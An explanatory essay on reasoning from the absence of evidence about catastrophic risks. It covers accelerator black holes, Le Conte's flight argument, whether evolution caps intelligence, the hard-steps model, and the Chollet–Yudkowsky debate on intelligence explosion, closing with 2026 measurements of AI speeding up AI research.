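The selection objection does not apply to this evidence. If black holes had destroyed the white dwarfs, we would still be here, and our telescopes would find none of that age. The white dwarfs' survival therefore does not have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, whichever rule one prefers for reasoning about one's own existence. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly cite the survival of stars more than ten billion years old and the fact that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole.

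Vacuum decay is the exception because its edge would travel at the speed of light, so we would be destroyed at the same moment we saw it destroy a distant star. We therefore cannot use telescopes to get a record unaffected by our own survival, and the dispute over the anthropic shadow still matters for this danger.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Tegmark and Bostrom then estimated the risk from accelerators. They put the natural rate of catastrophe at no more than one in a billion years. They also relied on a report by the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, which claimed that the relevant collisions happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often as they would in the laboratory's collider. Dividing the first figure by the second gave an annual risk of at most one in a trillion, which they called "reassuringly small".

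Kent objects that the same report gives a factor of only ten on its most cautious assumptions. The estimate requires the chance that those assumptions are correct to be small compared with one in a trillion, and nobody had shown that it was. He also doubts that one in a trillion is small enough when the loss would include six billion people and all future generations.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation of a tiny risk gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The probability people need must also allow for the argument being flawed:

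P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. One in a million is a low estimate of the chance of a serious mistake in any piece of theoretical physics. Kent's criticism suggests that Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation contained such a mistake, although they had given its result with 99.9% confidence.

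The best protection is to have several arguments that would have to fail separately. Giddings and Mangano start from strong theoretical reasons to expect that a microscopic black hole would evaporate in around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then suppose that it is stable instead, and that it still loses its electric charge, although they know of no consistent theory in which a black hole would do that without evaporating. They turn to the white dwarfs only after making both assumptions. A mistake about the stars would therefore create a danger only if the physics of evaporation were also wrong.

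## Evolution has not produced it: heavy flying animals and greater intelligence

White dwarfs reassured physicists because nature had already run the risky experiment many times. In November 1888 the American geologist Joseph Le Conte appealed to nature's experiments for the opposite purpose, to prove that people could never build something they badly wanted. Writing in *Popular Science Monthly*, he argued that natural selection had perfected the bird over ages and had still produced no flying animal heavier than about fifty pounds. A flying machine was therefore physically impossible. The argument needs three premises:

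1. Fifty pounds or so is the greatest weight at which an animal can fly.
2. No machine that people can build will do better than an animal.
3. A machine with its fuel and pilot would weigh at least three hundred pounds.

Geometry gives a reason to expect some such limit. If a bird doubles in length, breadth and thickness, its weight rises eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold, a relation known as the square-cube law. Each square foot of wing then has to hold up twice the weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast. For birds of the same shape, the power they need is roughly proportional to weight times speed, so the larger one also needs 1.4 times as much power from every pound of muscle. In general,

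power needed per pound ∝ (weight)^(1/6)

A bird 64 times as heavy as another needs twice the power per pound to fly. Muscle can supply only so much power per pound, so there is a limit to how heavy a flying animal can be.

Real birds follow the law fairly well. Mather's *Flying-Machines*, published in the same magazine in November 1885, gives a sparrow 2.7 square feet of wing per pound of weight and an Australian crane only 0.41. If the two birds had the same shape, these figures would make the crane 6.6 times as long as the sparrow and about 290 times as heavy. A one-ounce sparrow would then imply an eighteen-pound crane, which is on the heavy side but not absurd. Mather found the same numbers encouraging, reasoning that if heavy birds manage with so little wing for their weight, a heavy machine might too.

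### What was wrong with the argument about flight

In 1894, Le Conte published two faults he had found in his own argument. A bird's wing has to provide both lift and thrust. This is a poor arrangement, but evolution can only modify the limbs an animal already has, and no ancestor of the birds had anything that could turn into a propeller. An engineer can use a fixed wing for lift and a separate propeller for thrust. Mather had made a similar point about fish, whose tails he thought were far less efficient than a ship's screw. He added that copying a bird's motions was about as promising as designing a steam wagon by imitating a horse.

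The argument's other fault concerned fuel. Animals can burn food only so fast, a limit that engines don't share. Animals may well get more work out of each ounce of fuel, but staying in the air takes a high *rate* of work for every pound carried, and an inefficient engine can still achieve a higher rate.

The fifty-pound limit was a fair description of living animals but wrong about extinct ones. The heaviest flying birds today are bustards, and few exceed forty pounds. *Argentavis*, a bird that lived in Argentina about six million years ago, probably weighed around 150 pounds. *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile from the end of the age of the dinosaurs, weighed between 440 and 550 pounds on common recent estimates, although estimates have varied a great deal and at least one palaeontologist thinks it was too heavy to fly. Palaeontologists described both animals only in the 1970s and 1980s.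 If the usual view of *Quetzalcoatlus* is right, an animal heavier than Le Conte's smallest possible machine had already flown, so his own premises implied that flight was feasible.

Le Conte's estimate of the machine's weight held up best. The aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, two years after his death, weighed about 600 pounds empty and 750 with a pilot, which is fifteen times his limit. Three months later, Popular Science Monthly (1904) published a survey of aeronautics by the engineer Octave Chanute, before people understood the flight's significance.

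Mather estimated that a hypothetical 600-pound machine would need at least 18 horsepower to rise from the ground and about 7.5 to hold its place in a wind of 23 miles an hour. The Wrights had 12. Mather also insisted that a proper flying machine must lift itself off the ground, and he dismissed designs that needed a run-up, but the Wrights' machine took off along a rail. He was right to conclude from birds that flight was possible, but they were a poor guide to how it would be achieved.

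Le Conte's argument fails because natural selection never had a chance to produce an aeroplane, though it had well over a hundred million years to produce a heavier bird. Heavy flying animals were therefore about equally likely to be absent whether or not aeroplanes were possible. In the slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as other things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation.

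### Why people are not cleverer

The parallel argument about minds is that evolution would have produced greater intelligence than ours if it were possible and useful. On this view, human intelligence must be close to the limit, because no animal is more intelligent than a human.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this thought into a test for drugs, implants and other proposals to improve healthy people. They ask of any supposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", and call the question the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement probably has a hidden cost. They accept three kinds of answer:

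- **Changed tradeoffs.** The improvement would have cost our ancestors too much, but the price has since fallen.
- **Value discordance.** We want something other than the largest possible number of descendants.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection could not reach the improvement, or has not had time to.

All three apply to brains. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In a newborn the share is about 60%, so mother and child compete for food. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain could be fatal, whereas in a rich country today it would require a few extra meals. Walking upright restricts the size of the birth canal, which in turn restricted the size of a baby's head. Caesarean sections have eased that limit. A longer childhood would have let the brain grow more after birth, but it would have been much more dangerous among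 hunter-gatherers than it would be now.

None of this shows that a bigger brain would be much better. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) raises it to 0.4. These figures imply that brain size accounts for about 11% to 16% of the variance in cognitive ability among people.

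The tradeoffs that constrained the evolution of brains hardly matter for computers. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Childbirth also doesn't limit a data centre's size, as it does a brain's.

Value discordance arises because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and intelligence is only sometimes the best means. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that learning takes time to become useful, so an animal in a dangerous environment may die before a better brain has helped it much. People may value mathematical ability far beyond anything it adds to the number of their children. However, Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone who relies on this kind of answer should be able to explain how the improvement would have reduced reproduction. If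 no one can, the improvement might have a harmful effect that no one has identified, such as a serious illness.

Evolution is limited first by its materials. DNA codes for proteins, which work in watery cells with weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably could not have made fast silicon chips to assist the brain, however useful they might have been. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and a signal in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast as one in a nerve. These ratios do not tell us how much faster a machine could think, because a neuron does far more than a transistor, but they do show that much faster parts exist than those available to natural selection.

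Evolution also proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial on its own. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix, which is easily infected. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to eliminate it gradually, even if having none would be best. An engineer can plan several changes that would be useless or harmful individually and make them all at once.

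Even a change that pays from the start needs time to spread. If a gene gives its carriers an advantage s, its odds against the alternative grow by a factor of about 1 + s every generation. To go from one copy in 10,000 to half the population, it needs

ln(9,999) / s ≈ 9.2 / s generations

A gene with an advantage of 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread, or 230,000 years, which is roughly the age of our species. With an advantage of 10%, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit two copies, but the figures fit a gene that helps in a single copy. While a recessive gene is rare, almost no one inherits two copies, so with an advantage of 0.1% it would take around ten million generations to spread.

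Natural selection has also had very little time to raise human intelligence since farming began, only some 400 generations ago. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that we are probably about the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we were able to. We should therefore expect a species that asks this early whether its intelligence is the maximum to be near the minimum needed for civilisation. The cleverest people's brains evolved under the same constraints as everyone else's, so their small advantage over other people, which some doubters cite, is weak evidence of a general limit on intelligence.

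So evolution would probably have stopped near our level whether or not much greater intelligence is possible. The fact that it went no further is therefore weak evidence against superintelligence, though it isn't evidence for it either.

### Where the challenge still works

The challenge is much harder to answer when somebody proposes a small adjustment to the existing human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed that any simple change that greatly increased human intelligence would be a net evolutionary disadvantage. He called this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed the rule into what he calls the Algernon argument and used it to explain why most "smart drugs" disappoint.

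The reasoning is clearest for a drug that acts on the brain's existing chemistry. If a little more of some molecule made healthy people much cleverer with no drawback, a mutation that made the body produce more of it should have spread, and the body would already make the right amount. A drug that works must therefore have a small effect, have a drawback, or do something that evolution could not easily have done. The argument does not apply to people with a deficiency or an injury, because for them the drug only restores what evolution did produce.

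Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, do not clearly pass this test. Being awake uses more energy than sleeping, and we now have energy to spare. But sleep has other functions that nobody understands well, so sleeping less may have other drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about drugs that help people concentrate, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin). With these drugs, we can identify the drawback and see that it has shrunk. A hunter-gatherer absorbed in one task might not have noticed a predator, whereas an office worker can ignore the surroundings fairly safely.

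The objection to the drug also applies to a single genetic change that would make people much cleverer with no drawback. Chance mutations could have produced it, and if it also brought a large reproductive advantage, a few thousand years would have been enough for it to spread. In that case, its absence is decent evidence that no such change exists. This reasoning doesn't apply to a combination of thousands of changes with tiny effects, because selection acts on each one too weakly to have made them all common.

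Bostrom and Sandberg insist that the challenge stands if evolution could have got the same result by another route, even if it could not have used our method. A brain implant that only did what a slightly different dose of a natural hormone would do would face the same challenge as the drug, however advanced its electronics. An AI on fast hardware, with an energy supply millions of times the brain's, has no such biological equivalent.

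### Birds, brains and existence proofs

Mather ended his 1885 article by saying that birds "completely refute" those who thought a successful flying machine impossible. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same comparison for AI, arguing that brains show that intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, we can probably produce human-level AI before long, and so we probably will.

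A single bird disproves the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, and we don't need to estimate whether flight had the opportunity to evolve or whether we would have detected it. In the same way, a human brain disproves the claim that no physical system can reach human-level intelligence. Brains do not show that anything can be far more intelligent than a human. Arguing from brains that AI will reach human level before long also requires the premise that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

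Even granting that premise, copying evolution's search would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate, in one year, the nervous systems of all the world's animals over a billion years. They counted about 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects, and arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Shortcuts would reduce the requirement, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by five powers of ten or by twenty-five. Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search, just as the Wright brothers did not have to breed birds to build an airplane. But if engineers take a different route, the evolutionary argument gives only a general impression of how hard the problem is.

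The deeper problem is that this impression comes from a single success, which we were bound to see. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Intelligence may evolve on most planets that have life, or it may take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

Shulman's slides contrast this with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. We could have existed in a world where no animal had sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we should not expect to see it. The same is true of flight. Mather could infer from birds that flight was not wildly improbable, because he would have been there to write his article even if no animal had ever flown. We can't make the same inference from brains, because nobody would be here to make it if they had not evolved.

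Whether this objection succeeds depends on which of the two rules we use for reasoning about our own existence. Under SSA, if the reference class consists of intelligent beings that evolved, all of them will find intelligence in their past, whether it evolves easily or rarely. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and we can't infer from our own evolution how hard it was. Finding sonar on Earth, however, is evidence about how often sonar evolves. Someone who gave equal chances to sonar existing on 1% and on 100% of inhabited planets should favour the second by 100 to 1 after finding it here.

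SIA favours worlds with more observers like us, and if intelligence evolves easily, about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets will have them. A follower of SIA would therefore reject the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. Thomas's imaginary Martian, who exists whatever happens on Earth and watches only that planet, would also reject it on seeing intelligence evolve there. Critics of SIA regard its followers' confidence here as another case of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

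Under SIA, the best fit to Earth's history is a process that produces intelligence slowly but fairly reliably, not the easiest evolution imaginable. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it came so late.

### Crows and octopuses

Anyone who prefers SSA has to look at the details of Earth's history, and the most useful are those that our existence did not require. For example, the evolution of intelligence in octopuses is more useful evidence than its evolution in our ancestors, which had to happen for us to be here.

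The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and their relatives separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

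The step from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain seems to have happened several times. If it needed astronomical luck, we should expect to find it only among our own ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this repetition rules out many ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and so should lower the probability that it was.

According to Shulman, three explanations remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. Or there may be a very hard step between the minds of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees and our own. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by rare luck, have had a kind of nervous system that could evolve into something much better, and passed it on to all its descendants.

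The last possibility is hard to detect because hidden luck of this kind would look just like independent success. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different structures, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems arose only once, so there are no repeated origins to suggest that they evolve easily. Some zoologists have since argued from the genomes of comb jellies that neurons evolved twice, which would make their origin look less like a rare accident.

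The kinds of intelligence that crows and octopuses have also might not lead to greater intelligence. Similarly, chess programs beat people long before AI could do much else, but their methods did not extend easily to other tasks.

If the step from crow to human intelligence were easy, other species should have taken it too. None has, which suggests that the step is hard. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to reach human level tends to prevent a second. Humans have caused mass extinctions, including, they say, those of all the other hominids, and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. A rival therefore had only a very short time to appear, so its absence is weak evidence that the step is hard.

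### What the date of our arrival adds

The timing of human evolution is separate evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Human intelligence appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If it had appeared in the first 1%, we would suspect that it was very easy to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter concluded in 1983 that intelligence is probably very rare. We have no prior reason to expect the typical time to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star, rather than far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have arrived earlier, so it is probably far longer, and intelligence evolved unusually early on Earth by luck.

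The same model limits how many hard steps there were, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order, and each has a small constant chance per year, the probability of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that complete them within their habitable time T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left out of about 5.5 billion, so t/T is about 0.8.

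| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.21 |
| 13 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 0.012 |

Shulman treats seven hard steps as about the most that is plausible. That is a little strict, since a result with a 21% probability is not very surprising, and a 5% standard would allow thirteen. Either standard rules out hundreds of hard steps, provided that Earth would have stayed habitable for another billion years.

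For AI, the timing of the hard steps matters more than their number. On successful planets, each step before the last is equally likely to fall at any time before it, regardless of difficulty. If there were seven steps and the last produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the past six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is only about 0.8%. Evolution therefore almost certainly needed no more than one hard step to get from ape to human. Earlier steps may have included the origin of life or of many-celled bodies, which AI designers don't have to repeat. Shulman warned that, as a result, AI with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee might appear only a short time before AI with human abilities.

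## No self-improving process has run away so far

If AI did pass quickly from the abilities of a chimpanzee to those of a person, it might go much further. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that it would. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine cleverer than any person would design better machines than any person could. Those machines would design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Many doubters answer that the world is already full of things that improve themselves, and that these things improve at a steady pace.

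François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, made the best-known version of this case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". His argument relied on three things that had not happened.

No person has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes Chollet's conclusion that a single human cannot do it, "or else, over billions of trials, it would have already occurred".

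Chollet also pointed to people with extremely high IQs. If problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, he reasoned, they would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world, but they don't. He thought intelligence gets most of its power from its surroundings, meaning language, books, tools and other people, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

Chollet's last argument concerned feedback. Robots help to make better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, investors use money to make more money, and science builds on its own results. According to Chollet, none of these has run away because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or opponents push back. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

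Chollet accepted that a superhuman AI might exist one day. He expected civilisation as a whole to build it, but argued that the AI could not then design its own superior, "no more than any of us can". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the machine that would start an intelligence explosion, answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

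### Billions of brains, but few attempts

A human life counts as a trial only if the person tried to build AI. Nearly everyone who has ever lived died before computers existed, and few of the rest have worked on AI, so the trials have come from a comparatively small number of researchers over about seventy years. A commenter in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that Chollet's reasoning would show that nobody can ever solve an unsolved problem. That goes slightly too far, since many failed attempts by able people are some evidence that a problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts.

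Even if every life had been a serious attempt, we would learn little about AI from the result. No one has built an airliner or a computer chip alone, yet both exist. Chollet accepts this, so he expects civilisation to succeed where individuals fail. His conclusion about AI therefore depends on the further assumption that an AI would be in the position of one person. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so "one AI" may be more like a research institute than a researcher.

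Yudkowsky disputes the premise with examples from games. People spent many centuries working out how to play Go well, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of them after three days of playing against itself. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under four strong advisers, so a thousand brains are not a thousand times as good as one. These examples refute the general rule that no single system can outdo a whole civilisation. They don't show that AI research is like Go, where a program can easily play millions of games and every game has a clear result.

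### What geniuses fail to do

Chollet supported the argument from genius with IQ figures. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Around 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and Chollet doubted that many of them would do anything a tenth as important as Watson's work.

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because people with IQs between 120 and 135 outnumber those above 170 by more than 10,000 to one. Even if each person in the higher group were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, more than 90% of the great discoverers in the two groups would come from the lower group.

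Direct comparisons also count against Chollet's claim that a higher IQ stops mattering after a certain point. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed children who took a university entrance test at about age thirteen. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents. And IQ is a ranking turned into a number. A score of 170 puts someone ahead of all but about one person in 150,000, but it doesn't mean they have 1.7 times the average intelligence, so we can't use IQ to check whether power grows "in proportion" to intelligence.

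Yudkowsky's main reply is that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than his neighbours' or ten thousand times faster. It also could not have contained a complex mechanism that other people lacked. If a mechanism needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has the full set, which is too few for natural selection to favour those genes. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between people are small variations on one design.

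He then applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never come close to building a rocket, so if the range among chimpanzees were a limit, no human could walk on the Moon. Chollet can partly answer this, because he thinks culture as well as the brain raised people above other apes. He writes that a clever human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". But chimpanzees have had at least as long to accumulate a culture, and the obvious explanation for their failure is their brains.

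The reply works because it shows that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The mathematician John von Neumann was, by many accounts, the quickest thinker of the twentieth century. Even if a mind a hundred times as large as his and a million times as fast could transform the world, he would still have been about as impressive as he was. His failure to take over the world is therefore hardly evidence about whether such a mind could transform it.

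### Compilers, mice and chain reactions

In 2021 the science-fiction author Ted Chiang used compilers as an example of self-improvement. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Suppose they write a new version that produces faster code. The old compiler turns the new version into a program that works but runs slowly. That program then compiles its own source code into a copy that runs fast. Compiling it again changes nothing. The build process for GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, tests for this by compiling the compiler three times and reporting an error if the last two copies differ.

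The process stops because it improves only speed. A faster compiler is no better at finding new ways to optimize code, which programmers still have to devise. An intelligence explosion would require AI to get better at the work of improving itself. Chiang doubted that this was any easier for a machine than for a person, and asked how someone with an IQ of 300 would raise another person's to 350.

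In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the pseudonymous writer cowtrix replied that a step from 300 to 301 would be enough if it could be repeated. Developers can also make an AI more capable by giving it more computing power, even if they don't understand how it works, whereas nobody can attach a second brain to a person. Small steps are enough only if they don't shrink or slow down too much. If each gain is half the last, even endless repetition adds up to only twice the first gain.

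In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used the example of an organisation led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his group build tools to help people think and use them to build better tools. The group invented the computer mouse and gave an early demonstration of video conferencing, but it never outgrew the rest of the world, and companies such as Xerox and Apple turned many of its ideas into products. Hanson thought machine intelligence might cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to a month or less, but he doubted that one small project could outgrow everybody else, because none ever had.

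Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the process, since the inventors' brains stayed the same. He also raised a case that is harder to reconcile with his own view. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for discoveries using rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for making revisions. It helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, but then it stopped improving. Eurisko is better evidence than robots or empires because it worked on its own means of improvement. It shows that such a process can stall, although it was one simple program on the computers of the day.

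Yudkowsky responds to the familiar examples in general by arguing that feedback loops differ enormously in speed. He regards "precedented, therefore harmless" as a fallacy, like arguing that people could manage a supernova because they have managed hydrogen bombs.

The history of nuclear physics supports him. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. If k is 0.99, one neutron starts a chain that averages 100 neutrons and then dies out. If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows by 1% every generation until something stops it. Before December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group had built many piles of uranium and graphite, and every chain reaction had died out. Someone who counted only the failures would have become more confident with each pile that a lasting reaction was impossible. Fermi measured k, saw it rise as the materials and design improved,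 and correctly predicted that a larger pile would sustain a reaction.

Chollet also claimed that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky gave a clear counterexample, world output, which grew roughly tenfold in the six decades after 1950, or nearly 4% a year, despite wars and shortages. This refutes the claim that such systems can only grow linearly. But steady exponential growth is far from an explosion, so Chollet's weaker claim, that familiar feedback loops don't keep accelerating, still stands. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about the recent history of science, though he blamed bureaucracy.

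Chollet's *The Singularity is not coming* argues that science progresses linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. Whether progress is linear depends partly on the unit used to measure it. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is exponential growth if we count transistors and linear growth if we count doublings. Physics has no natural unit of progress. Chollet's more important observation is that science has needed many more people to keep up its pace.

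### How much each improvement helps the next

What remains in dispute is how much each improvement in AI would help with the next one. Let C be an AI's capability at AI research, measured, for example, by how many average researchers could do the same work. A simple model makes its growth proportional to a power of C:

dC/dt = kC^p

The time C takes to double is then proportional to C^(1 − p), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

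| p | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | 512 years | Growth in a straight line |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | Growth slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | Infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 17 hours | Infinite after 24 months |

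If p is greater than 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth would accelerate until it hit some limit that the model leaves out. Yudkowsky warns against taking comfort in such a limit, because it could be far above human ability.

A post by CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, works out a case close to the top row. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. CITP finds it plausible that each further gain in designing machines is harder to get, as in chess.

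The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows for a result between exploding and fizzling out, in which self-improvement multiplies the speed of progress by some factor. Bottlenecks can produce this result. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the total falls to 84 days and development is 1.19 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, development would be only 1.25 times as fast.

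Yudkowsky accepts that AI progress has bottlenecks. He guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up by a factor of five at most, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up by a factor of 50. Either would still be a very large change.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that p is unlikely to stay high. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Computing power seems to bring diminishing returns too, since programs in fields such as chess and weather forecasting have needed exponentially more of it for roughly linear gains. Thorstad also cites bottlenecks and physical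 limits, and concludes that people who predict an explosion need much stronger evidence that growth would accelerate and keep accelerating.

His point about computing power also depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows whether the rating or the odds is the better guide to how useful an AI would be in research.

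The best answer on ideas is that progress can require more and more researchers and still explode, provided that progress itself supplies the researchers. Economists often use an equation like this one:

growth rate of C = k × R^λ / C^β

Here R is the amount of research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder as C rises. While people do the research, R depends on how many of them organisations hire. Whatever the values of λ and β, if R grows by a steady percentage each year, C eventually does too, at λ/β times the growth rate of R. We should therefore expect a record of steady progress by human researchers whether or not AI researchers would cause an explosion.

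Once AI does the research, R rises with C. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate becomes proportional to C^(λ − β), which means that

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth then accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. We can estimate that ratio from the record of human research, and chips are a poor example for Thorstad's argument. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so λ/β is about 5. If λ is 1, then β is 0.2 and p is 1.8. Improvements were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent an explosion if better chips had been able to design chips.

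The ratio is different in other fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy as a whole imply a ratio of only about a third, which puts p far below 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, fitted similar equations to several kinds of software and got some ratios above 1 and some below.

Even a precise estimate based on human researchers might not apply to AI. Yudkowsky points out that every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas a company can copy an AI that already knows it. This could make λ higher for AI. But AI research needs experiments, which require chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, research effort can't rise in proportion to C, and p will be lower than the formula gives. Past data don't help much in estimating how much lower, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together.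 This is the strongest part of Thorstad's case, and Yudkowsky's replies to Chollet don't settle it.

### The measurements of 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work in leading laboratories for people to start measuring its effect. That September the writer Ramez Naam still took the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), whose title is the argument from absence. The blog Noahpinion introduced the piece as "A skeptic's take on Recursive Self-Improvement". Several measurements followed within weeks.

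In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, supported Naam. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and reported that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved. Yet AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Both can be true if coding takes up a small part of the time needed to develop a model, or if the time people save on typing goes into checking.

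On November 29, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. This may not contradict the October safety report. The article used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could happen without a measurable change in the overall pace. The safety report is better evidence on speed, at least until October, because it addressed that question directly.

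Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. METR thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

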